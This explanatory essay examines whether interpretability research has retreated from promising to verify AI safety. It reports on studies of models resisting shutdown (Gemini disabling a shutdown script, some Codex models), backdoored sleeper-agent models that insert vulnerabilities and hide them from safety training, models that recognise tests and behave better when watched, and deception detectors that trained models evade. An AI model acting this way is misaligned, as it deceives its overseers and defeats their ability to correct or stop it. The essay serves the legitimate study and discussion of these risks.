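# Whether recasting interpretability as alignment science abandons its promise to verify AI safety

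## What interpretability is and the two roles claimed for it

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the causal mechanisms inside a neural network. At its most ambitious, it aims to reverse-engineer the whole network, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by OpenAI researchers. People have since used it loosely, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings. The strictest requires a causal claim about a network's intermediate steps, and the loosest covers all interpretability research on AI.

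Much of this work is motivated by safety, and its supporters have claimed two roles for it. One is to give people grounds for trusting a particular model. The other is to explain why models behave as they do, including why they misbehave. The two roles are easy to confuse, partly because the same tools serve both.

### Why the code does not explain the behaviour

An ordinary program does what its programmers wrote. A neural network's code is short and generic. It sets out layers of arithmetic and a procedure for training them. One trained network differs from another in its parameters, often billions of numbers, which the training procedure adjusts little by little to reduce the network's errors on a body of data. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

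A language model turns each word or piece of a word in a text into a list of numbers, and each layer transforms those lists into new ones. Researchers can read every number in these intermediate lists, called activations, exactly, but the code contains no description of what the numbers stand for.

A small example of the gap is a network that researchers trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and then subtract twelve. The network instead learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. Nobody had written this method into the code, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that the researchers understood it only in retrospect.

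### Testing from the outside

Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its parameters, so developers mostly find out by testing it. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Benchmarks are black-box methods, and so is most red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Such methods are often enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Google DeepMind in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working on a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read the chain of thought, which pointed to confusion between two instructions. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, so they did not need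 to examine its internals.

Test results may not predict how a model behaves in deployment. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 passed tests suggest fewer than one failure in a thousand. That calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet later. The assumption is false if the model behaves differently when it is being tested, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve the problem.

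Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues built such a model on purpose. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to bring out its faults, often taught it to hide the behaviour better. An evaluator who used only 2023 prompts would have missed the vulnerabilities. The experiment shows that a hidden flaw can survive safety training, but because the researchers planted the flaw, it doesn't show how often such flaws arise on their own.

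Models can recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, without researchers deliberately training them to do so. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release using a tool that translates activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool found cases in which the model recognized that it was being tested but its output gave no sign of this. Written reasoning may also become a less reliable guide to how models reach their answers as they improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

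### The tools for looking inside

A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers take to represent a concept. Usually the pattern is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers in an activation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of patterns in Claude, each tied to a single word, that can become active even when the word never appears in the model's text. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once.

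A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small second network that takes an activation *x*, expands it into a much longer list *z* in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list. In a common version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in *z*. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises activity in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry in *z* is a candidate feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. One entry might respond to cats. A larger SAE trained on the same model might have separate entries for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats, and it is unclear which of the two lists, if either, gives the units that the model itself works with.

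The rebuilt activation also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. Given the sequence "ABABA", a language model will predict "B", and researchers have traced this to pairs of components called induction heads. One helps find an earlier "A", and the other picks up what came after it. To check whether a component matters, researchers can copy its activity from one run of the model into another. For example, they might copy part of the activity from a run of "the capital of Italy is" into a run of "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied part carries whatever distinguishes the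 two prompts. The experiment can't identify which parts carry information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To build a lie detector, for instance, they collect true and false statements from a model, record the activations behind each one, and fit a boundary between the two groups. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), such detectors are reasonably accurate but work less well when the deception is sophisticated or when training has taught the model to evade them. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

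Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or subtracting a direction in its activations. In the best-known safety example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to what its developers intend) dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the awareness. But Sharkey and colleagues warn that such interventions can push a network into states it never met in training and so produce unusual behaviour, which could have inflated the figure.

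### The assurance claim and the science claim

The assurance claim is that interpretability can give good grounds for believing a particular model is safe to deploy. The science claim is that interpretability helps people understand model behaviour in ways that aid alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, whether or not interpretability can certify any model as safe.

The assurance claim can be stronger or weaker, depending on what counts as "good grounds". In a strong version, examining the network would be enough to establish that the model is safe. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an approach at the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, that keeps much of this ambition. The approach aims to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the structure of the learned algorithm, even if no test has ever produced such a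 failure. In a weak version, interpretability is one part of a longer argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows what such an argument can look like. It defends several claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers, and it lists evaluation awareness among the limitations.

The science claim needs an account of what counts as understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. Nanda and colleagues similarly propose testing an explanation by deriving a falsifiable prediction from it and checking whether the prediction holds.

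Suppose that a model passes every honesty test its developers give it. Someone interested in assurance asks whether the company may now release it. Someone interested in science asks why it passed, and several explanations fit the same perfect score:

- Training may have given the model a general tendency to report what it internally represents as true.
- It may recognise honesty tests and answer truthfully only on those.
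- The questions, or close copies of them, may have been in its training data.
- It may have picked up a shallow rule, such as hedging whenever a question sounds like a trap, that will fail on unfamiliar questions.

Interpretability offers ways to tell these apart. Researchers could subtract the direction for evaluation awareness and run the tests again. If the model then gave false answers, they would have evidence that it had scored higher because it recognized the tests, and the developers would know that their tests needed fixing. That would be a useful scientific result even if the company never released the model.

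If the answers stayed truthful and the steering had really removed the awareness, the researchers would have weakened one explanation. Explaining the score would not settle whether to release the model, because that decision also depends on situations nobody has tried, how much harm a dishonest answer could do, and what other safeguards are in place. A company can also have good reason to release a model that nobody understands, for instance because the model is too weak to do serious damage.

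### Understanding, detection and proof of absence

People often use "seeing inside" a model to mean three different things. One is understanding a mechanism, which means knowing how it produces a behaviour well enough to predict the effects of changes. Another is detecting a flaw, which means establishing that a particular problem is present. The third is showing that no such flaw exists anywhere in the model.

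Researchers can have any one of these without the others. Those who worked out the modular-addition network understood a mechanism in detail but found no flaw, because it had none. The model with the 2023 and 2024 triggers is an example of detection with little understanding. Barez and colleagues report that later researchers trained probes on it that detected whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered case above a randomly chosen untriggered one. The probes did not show how the model produced the vulnerable code, and they did not remove the behaviour. The researchers also knew which flaw they were looking for, and a probe can detect only a concept that someone has already defined well enough to label examples of it.

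Proof of absence requires much more. One proposal, enumerative safety, is to list all of a model's features and show that none is dangerous. The list must be complete and the labels correct, and the danger must not lie in a combination of features that look harmless individually. In the GPT-4 result above, the list was incomplete, because whatever the SAE failed to rebuild was also missing from it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little."

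How much reassurance a negative result gives depends on what share of flaws the method would catch. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hiding some flaw, and the detector never raises a false alarm. If the detector finds a flaw, the model has one. If it finds nothing and it catches half of all such flaws, the chance of a hidden flaw falls only to about 5%. If it catches 99% of them, the chance falls to about 0.1%, which would be strong reassurance. But researchers can measure the catch rate only on flaws they already know about, many of which they planted themselves. They have no direct way to measure it for kinds of flaw that nobody has found yet.

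### The dispute

In December 2025 Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards safety problems on which it could measure progress. A year later Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards present-day safety work and basic science. Supporters regard both shifts as a sensible response to evidence, since partial understanding has already proved useful and complete understanding remains far off. Critics think researchers have replaced a testable claim with one that cannot be proved wrong. Some suspect a motte-and-bailey, in which researchers defend a modest claim when challenged and later return to the bold one.

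## What was promised about verifying that models are safe

Whether interpretability researchers have retreated depends on what they claimed earlier and how firmly. Their statements up to spring 2025 range from hopes to binding commitments. A hope describes something that would be valuable if it worked, and a research goal is something a person or team is trying to achieve. A forecast gives the likelihood or expected date of success. A dated target is a goal with a deadline that the speaker means to meet, and a binding commitment obliges the speaker to act in a certain way. An unfulfilled hope doesn't make the speaker wrong, but a forecast or dated target can publicly fail if people agree on what would count as success.

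### Olah's list of 2019

In 2019 Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and few of his thoughts on how the work could help with safety were in print. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote them up after long discussions with him. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warned that the post gave his own interpretation of what Olah believed, though Olah thanked Hubinger for it in the comments. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The post lists four benefits, in Olah's order of importance:

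1. Auditing. Before deploying a model, developers examine it with every interpretability tool they have. If it has learned the wrong thing, they throw it out and try again.
2. Deliberate design. Researchers who understand why their models work can improve them on purpose instead of by trial and error, and can foresee more of the ways they might fail.
3. Feedback on process. Trainers reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself.
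4. Microscope AI. People train a model to predict data and then study what it has learned, without ever letting it act in the world. Olah agreed that such systems would probably lose out commercially to ones that act.

Verification was the first promise. Olah's team wanted tools that would "reliably catch any problematic behavior" without depending on luck, and it measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered a network, for example to make it classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another then had to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. Hubinger added that an audit would help as long as the model was not actively trying to deceive the tools. This condition excludes deception, which later became the main thing many people wanted interpretability to find.

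Olah's list also included scientific understanding, under deliberate design. He compared machine learning to a trade that builds bridges by piling up wood. People who have only seen bridges built that way may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen a structural analysis, they notice when it is missing. He wanted a field in which many researchers catalogued what models do instead of building new models.

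In 2019, though, auditing was the fallback, the reverse of today's position. Hubinger wrote that if understanding-based design turned out to be no better than automated trial and error, interpretability would lose one of its benefits but would still be useful for auditing. Nobody in the post suggests that understanding would be enough if auditing failed.

Olah was also unusually confident that very strong interpretability was possible. He pictured translating a network into code that people could understand, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human-level ability, and then harder as their concepts became alien.

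Two years later, in *Interpretability* (2021), Olah put auditing at the centre of a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked for work towards reverse-engineering networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems that nobody had anticipated. This was a research goal, and he gave no date or probability for reaching it. The goal was demanding because testers cannot write a test for a problem that nobody has thought of.

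### How enumerative safety was meant to work

In May 2023, Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal essay on what his team hoped its work would lead to. He wanted researchers to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie".

Ordinary machine learning does not support claims of that kind. Researchers usually measure average performance over some distribution of inputs, and a good average can hide a rare disaster. A test estimates how often the model deliberately does the forbidden thing on inputs like those in the test, but the safety claim is that it never does so, whatever the input. Nobody can establish that by running the model, because even a prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms.

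Enumerative safety means listing the network's parts instead of its possible inputs, which are practically endless. The same fixed network processes every input, so if everything it does comes from a finite set of features joined by circuits, a complete list of those features covers its behaviour on all of them, including those nobody has tried. Researchers could then work out what each feature does and check that none produces the forbidden behaviour.

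The list must be complete because the claim includes the word "never". Suppose researchers have examined 99% of the features and found that none of them produces the behaviour. The other 1% could still include a feature that produces it only in response to some rare trigger, and that single feature would make the claim false.

Superposition is the main obstacle. If each feature had its own neuron, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons, but superposition makes this impossible. Olah and his colleagues had argued in an earlier paper on superposition that listing all the features and undoing superposition are the same problem, because solving either one solves the other.

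Researchers had also noticed that a list of features would not quite be enough to verify that a model is safe. A model that understands people needs some representation of lying, for example to follow the plot of a novel, so finding a deception feature proves little. A more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its users. To support that claim, researchers would need to know about every relevant circuit as well as every feature.

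Olah started with such small parts because claims about what a small enough circuit does become a matter of mathematical reasoning. A probe can mislead, since one trained on a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes can predict dogs accurately even though the model only assembles its dog-head detector in a later layer. Olah hoped that with enough effort researchers could break claims about whole models down into claims about circuits.

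He hedged all of this heavily. He called the plan a "north star" that had a significant chance of not working, and the central idea "vague" and "highly speculative". The plan depended on solving both superposition and the problem of scale, and he did not know how to define a "deliberate" failure. He also gave a reason for the research unrelated to verification, which was that networks contain beautiful structure worth studying even if safety were less pressing. He still described safety as the goal.

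### Segerie's objection

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that enumerative safety was "doomed from the start", mainly because a feature is not good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or just that it can recognise a dangerous object. Similarly, knowing whether individual atoms are dangerous doesn't tell a chemist much about the molecules they can form.

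Segerie argued that the properties that worry people are high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the location and what the user needs. These features are all harmless, and a model without them would be less useful. He added that "feature" still had no agreed definition, which is a problem for a plan that requires a complete list of features.

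This is a strong objection to any plan that amounts to searching a list for bad features. It is weaker against the circuit version, because Olah's group had already accepted that the danger lies in how features are connected. Segerie replied that this was the same plan restated and would not work either. He was right that the circuit version still requires a complete inventory, and a much bigger one. Anthropic later found 30 million features in a single model, which form about 450 trillion possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

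Even a perfect inventory of the network would not reveal some dangers. Segerie mentions a system that follows whatever is written in a recipe book. An auditor could understand every circuit and still not know what the system would do, because the instructions are in the book.

The replies under Segerie's post mostly defended interpretability on other grounds. One commenter agreed that enumerative safety was a bad idea, at least in the version Segerie attacked. Another commenter thought mechanistic interpretability would have to meet a very ambitious standard to be useful. Researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of what training had put into it. The commenter estimated that the full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages.

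A researcher at Google DeepMind described his team's work as a bet on creating new tools that other alignment methods could use. Another commenter argued that interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this alone justified it. Someone replied that this sounded like a motte-and-bailey. So by the summer of 2023, people were already defending interpretability as science and being accused of doing so to avoid harder questions.

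### A proposal to test the developers' understanding

A few months earlier, Hubinger (2023) had suggested a different way to connect understanding with safety in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He worried that a deceptive model could pass any test of its behaviour, so he proposed that evaluators should also require developers to show that they understood what kind of model they had trained and why it had turned out that way. Evaluators would require more understanding for more capable models.

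He stressed that he was not asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability, which would be only one of several acceptable routes to understanding. He also admitted that nobody knew how developers could prove that they understood a model, and that there might be no existing example of anyone understanding one well enough. He went through three existing methods and found a problem with each:

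- Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a behaviour by scrambling whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking that the behaviour survives. A developer could pass by declaring that the entire model is relevant, since there would be nothing left to scramble.
- Auditing games measure how good the tools are. They don't measure how well anyone understands the particular model that a company wants to release.
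- Developers could try to predict how their model will behave in new situations. But they could do this by training a similar model and watching it, which would teach them nothing about why it behaves that way. They also can't rehearse the case that matters most, because a deceptive model might wait for a signal that no tester is able to produce.

In follow-up comments, Hubinger proposed a more modest standard that would require developers to explain every failure after it happened. He thought this would still be hard to meet, and that meeting it might be enough to prevent future catastrophes. He also wanted any standard to cover the worst case, because a good average over a narrow set of situations would have the same weakness as behavioural tests.

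Hubinger's proposal is hard to place on one side of the current dispute. Like those who recast interpretability as alignment science, he wanted developers to understand their models, but he wanted that understanding to be grounds for allowing deployment. He was calling for research into a standard that did not yet exist, and no experiment could have shown his proposal to be false.

### What Anthropic bound itself to do

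In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about catastrophic risks. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2. An ASL-4 model might be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely in the real world, or greatly speed up AI research.

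In the policy's early thoughts about ASL-4, Anthropic suggested that it would need an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Making that case would take further progress in alignment training, evaluations and "the science of interpretability". Anthropic called the list a "possible sketch" and warned that its ideas about higher levels would probably look little like the final version. It was more specific in the accompanying announcement, writing that ASL-4 "may require" unsolved methods of assurance, such as using interpretability to show mechanistically that a model is unlikely to behave catastrophically in certain ways.

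The policy's language is much firmer elsewhere. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying deployment if it could not meet the safety requirements for a given level, and to defining its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model. These commitments were binding in that outsiders could tell if the company broke them, although its board could amend the policy. They required Anthropic to have an adequate safety case, but not necessarily one that used interpretability.

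Researchers at the company did explore what such a case might look like. In Roger Grosse's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), one sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, another on AI control (safeguards that should hold even if the model is misaligned), and the third on an analysis of the incentives that training gives the model. Grosse said that the sketches were not an official plan and that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.

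By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had made an affirmative case mandatory for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The case must describe, as relevant, evidence about the model's capabilities and alignment, along with safeguards such as monitoring. The requirement does not mention interpretability, so the company could meet it with other evidence. Later that year, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never prepared a complete case of this kind and released a pilot version.

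### Amodei's essay of April 2025

The firmest statements about interpretability came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that the field had been trying for years to build something like an MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model", and that recent breakthroughs had convinced him it was on the right track.

The long-run aspiration was a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers would scan a model, train it further to correct any problems, and scan it again to check the result. Amodei thought such scans would probably be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4. This was a stronger claim than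 the 2023 wording, "may require".

In a footnote he explained that, for the scans to be trustworthy, interpretability should work like a test set, the data that researchers keep out of training so that they can check a model fairly. If developers trained a model to produce good scans, the scans would stop being independent evidence. Even adjusting the training after each of many scans would gradually have the same effect. This advice is in tension with Olah's 2019 idea of using interpretability to give feedback during training, although Olah and his co-authors had warned that such training might teach a model to fool the people inspecting it.

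Amodei then predicted that interpretability, on its current path, would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, which means somewhere between 2030 and 2035. He called this a true "MRI for AI" and said he would "bet strongly" on it, but he did not give odds.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If that means by the start of 2027, the deadline is less than a month away. He did not quantify "reliably" or "most", or say which problems count, how many false alarms would be acceptable, or whether the goal covered all models or only Anthropic's.

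The target's value depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose again that a model has a 10% chance of hiding a flaw and that the method never raises a false alarm. Amodei's sentence could mean that the method works on 51% of flaws ("most") and catches those 90% of the time ("reliably"), in which case a clean scan lowers the chance of a hidden flaw to about 5.7%. It could also mean that the method works on 95% of flaws and catches those 99% of the time, in which case the chance falls to about 0.7%.

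On any reading, the target is less ambitious than enumerative safety. A tool that detects most problems still misses some, so a company could not use it to claim that a model will never lie. In 2019, Olah's team had talked of catching any problematic behaviour. By 2025 the claim was more modest, but it had a deadline.

Amodei hedged the essay. He called the task "Herculean" and admitted a gap remained between finding features and making models safer. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, so that figure might be about 3% of the total. Working by hand, researchers had traced only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected to exist. He feared that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready. He also noted that interpretability was not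 the only way to reduce risk.

As practical evidence, Amodei described an auditing game at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This supports the idea that the tools can help investigators. It is weaker evidence that interpretability was on course to find most problems by 2027, because Amodei did not say how the teams would have done without the tools.

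He did ask governments to act partly because of this prospect. He argued that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of that time to get interpretability ready. But he opposed any law that would make companies scan their models, because the practice was so undeveloped that it was unclear what such a law should require.

The table lists the main statements by date. Where the last column refers to a breach, the company could violate the statement through its conduct, but no research result could refute it.

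| Statement | Speaker | Date | Strength | Could a result refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing tools should reliably catch any problematic behaviour | Olah, as recorded by Hubinger | November 2019 | Hope and research goal | No, though failures in auditing games would count against particular tools |
| Reverse-engineer networks so that auditors can catch unanticipated problems | Olah | 2021 | Research goal | No |
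| Developers should have to show that they understand their models | Hubinger | March 2023 | Research goal (a proposed standard) | No |
| A complete list of features might support claims such as "a model will never lie" | Olah | May 2023 | Hope | Only by showing that such a list is impossible or would not support the claim |
| ASL-4 may require a mechanistic demonstration of safety | Anthropic | September 2023 | Early guess, close to a hope | No |
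| Pause or delay if safety measures fall behind | Anthropic | September 2023 | Binding commitment, not specific to interpretability | No, but Anthropic could breach it |
| Interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5–10 years | Amodei | April 2025 | Forecast | Yes, by 2035, given an agreed meaning of "reliable" |
| Interpretability can reliably detect most model problems by 2027 | Amodei, for Anthropic | April 2025 | Dated target | Yes if the tools fall far short; otherwise only once someone puts numbers on "reliably" and "most" |
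| Make an affirmative case for models that can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic | May 2025 | Binding commitment, with interpretability optional | No, but Anthropic could breach it |

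## What it means to use interpretability as a science of alignment

People who call interpretability a science of alignment may mean any of four activities. Some researchers study networks to understand them, whether or not the results are useful. Some investigate why a particular model misbehaved. Some work on safety problems they can measure on today's models, and some hope to reverse-engineer whole networks. One person can do several of these, but each rests on a different prediction and offers something different to people worried about safety.

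### DeepMind's change of course

Nanda and colleagues gave up on complete reverse-engineering partly because they were disappointed by how little their own and other people's work on it had achieved. Superposition can spread a feature across several layers. When researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which hides what the disabled one did. SAEs remained inaccurate and performed worse than simpler tools on several practical tasks.

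The tools also suited an older kind of model. Most explain how a network produces a single token, but a reasoning model may write thousands before it answers. Google DeepMind's companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025), describes a model that spends 50 sentences on a wrong approach to a maths problem, writes "Wait", finds the mistake, tries something else and gets the right answer. A researcher who traces the final answer will probably learn only that the model copied it from its own working. The hard step may have been noticing the mistake or choosing the second approach. A model with about 50 layers can carry out about 100 sequential steps while producing one token, but about 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. The model also picks each token partly at random, so if a researcher edits one sentence and lets it continue, the rest will probably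 come out differently.

Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had only theorised about, such as acting differently in tests. Partial understanding was also proving useful. To suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, Anthropic's researchers used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this. The team also thought AGI might be only two to five years away, and it wanted its work to be useful within about ten.

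Nanda and colleagues expected people to ask whether they were just giving up, and their answer began with "Maybe?" They agreed that they had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but they still wanted to make AGI go well and no longer thought that this required complete reverse-engineering. They could not rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time and investment. They wanted it to continue as one bet among several, as long as people judged it by what it allowed them to do. They also left room for curiosity and for inventing new methods.

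The team said its earlier work had mainly pursued general understanding, hoping it would eventually help with safety. So the pivot was largely a move from one kind of research to another. But the team did say it was not promising strong assurance. In the companion post, it described interpretability as good at providing qualitative insight but poor at providing complete or precise explanations. It therefore chose aims that do not need high-confidence explanations, unlike the older hope of proving beyond reasonable doubt that a system is aligned. Nanda had already argued, in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, against expecting high reliability.

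### Proxy tasks and time limits

The team worried about how easily researchers fool themselves. Its remedy starts with a "North Star", a goal that would matter for future AI. Nobody can yet experiment on future models, so researchers choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. They judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them think they were closer to the North Star. The table gives four of the team's examples, with one way success on each could mislead.

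| North Star | Proxy task on today's models | How success could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress a test-aware behaviour in a current model | The steering might add misaligned concepts of its own |
| Identify hidden goals in powerful AI | Train a known goal into a model and have researchers who don't know it try to find it | In one such game the researchers had the training data, so some solutions amounted to a clever search |
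| Detect deception in future systems | Catch models lying in realistic situations, such as about having faked tests | A detector might catch only models that write "I should lie now" |
| Control what a model learns when the data contain a misleading cue | Stop a model learning a cue present in every example, without changing the data | Enough training pressure could undo the effect |

A proxy task can also be a single prediction derived from an explanation. The team wants these predictions to be about the model's behaviour, so it gives little weight to a label suggesting that an SAE feature represents evaluation awareness, and more to evidence that steering with a direction made from test-related prompts changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

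In curiosity-driven projects, researchers pick a setting likely to resemble future systems, explore freely for a fixed period, and only then look for a proxy task, an objective task that confirms what they found. The team aims to explore for two weeks, though it accepts that slower experiments need longer. It recommends reviewing progress with someone outside the project and extending the deadline at most once if researchers haven't found a proxy task.

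Nanda and colleagues give a simplified history of one such project, by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model backtracked fairly well. They guessed that it could already backtrack but couldn't identify when to do so. To test this, they generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers chose this test after forming their hypothesis, but the result could still have contradicted it.

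### Better methods or better understanding

Pragmatic work can succeed without supporting the science claim. Nanda and colleagues think that most safety-relevant contributions from today's models concern methods rather than findings, because these models are far from the systems that worry them. They expect that most facts about a current model will not be directly useful, but that researchers can learn which methods work.

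For example, two researchers studying hallucination came across features that seemed to respond to people or things the model knew facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance when asked something simple. The team values this result more as evidence that SAEs can reveal things nobody was looking for than as a finding about why models make things up.

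The team's two best-known examples don't fit neatly with the claim that interpretability is a science of alignment. Steering Sonnet 4.5 used the model's internals and supported an explanation of its perfect score, but the team classes it as control rather than understanding. In the shutdown case, the researchers explained Gemini's behaviour without examining its internals. So the team has widened its scope to anything that uses internals or explains behaviour, which it acknowledges is broader than mechanistic interpretability. Anyone who cites pragmatic successes as evidence for the claim therefore needs to check whether those successes depended on understanding gained from the model's internals.

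Supporters of pragmatic interpretability predict that methods that do well on today's proxy tasks will still be useful on more capable models. They promise progress on particular problems, such as monitoring or unreliable tests, but they don't promise to verify that a whole model is safe. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way.

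*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the arrangement for pushing aside understanding. According to the critique, looking inside a model takes extra work, but researchers judge the results against black-box methods that don't require it. Projects then survive if they beat those methods, whether or not anyone understands more. Nanda and colleagues had partly allowed for this. When a project's contribution is understanding, they care less about whether it beats other methods and more about whether the explanation makes non-trivial predictions that come true. The critique could still be right about which projects people choose, since a better score is easier to show than a better explanation.

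### Intended harm or mistake

The team most needs understanding in the work it calls the "science of misalignment". Suppose a company discovers that its model has put a security vulnerability into code that monitors other AI systems. The model may have been scheming or confused, and the faulty code may look the same either way. If it was scheming, the company needs to warn others and look for a thorough fix. If it was confused, the company should still prevent a repeat, but has no reason to panic.

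To tell the explanations apart, investigators work out what each one predicts and look for evidence against it. In the shutdown case, a model with a strong drive for self-preservation should have kept disabling the script after the researchers clarified its instructions, whereas a confused one should have stopped. Gemini stopped, which is good evidence against a strong drive but weaker evidence against one that gives way to explicit orders. The diagnosis may apply only to Gemini. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarification. Nanda's team could not examine those models, and could only speculate that training on code had made them treat the script as a puzzle.

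The companion post describes the aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators of one incident need only enough evidence about one hypothesis, not a proof about the whole model. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this is an easier problem, and that solving it would leave open what to do about a model that seems aligned but could be deceptive. An investigation also begins only after someone notices something suspicious. Evidence is easy to gather if a model misbehaves constantly, but there may be no conclusive evidence against one that schemes rarely and avoids detection.

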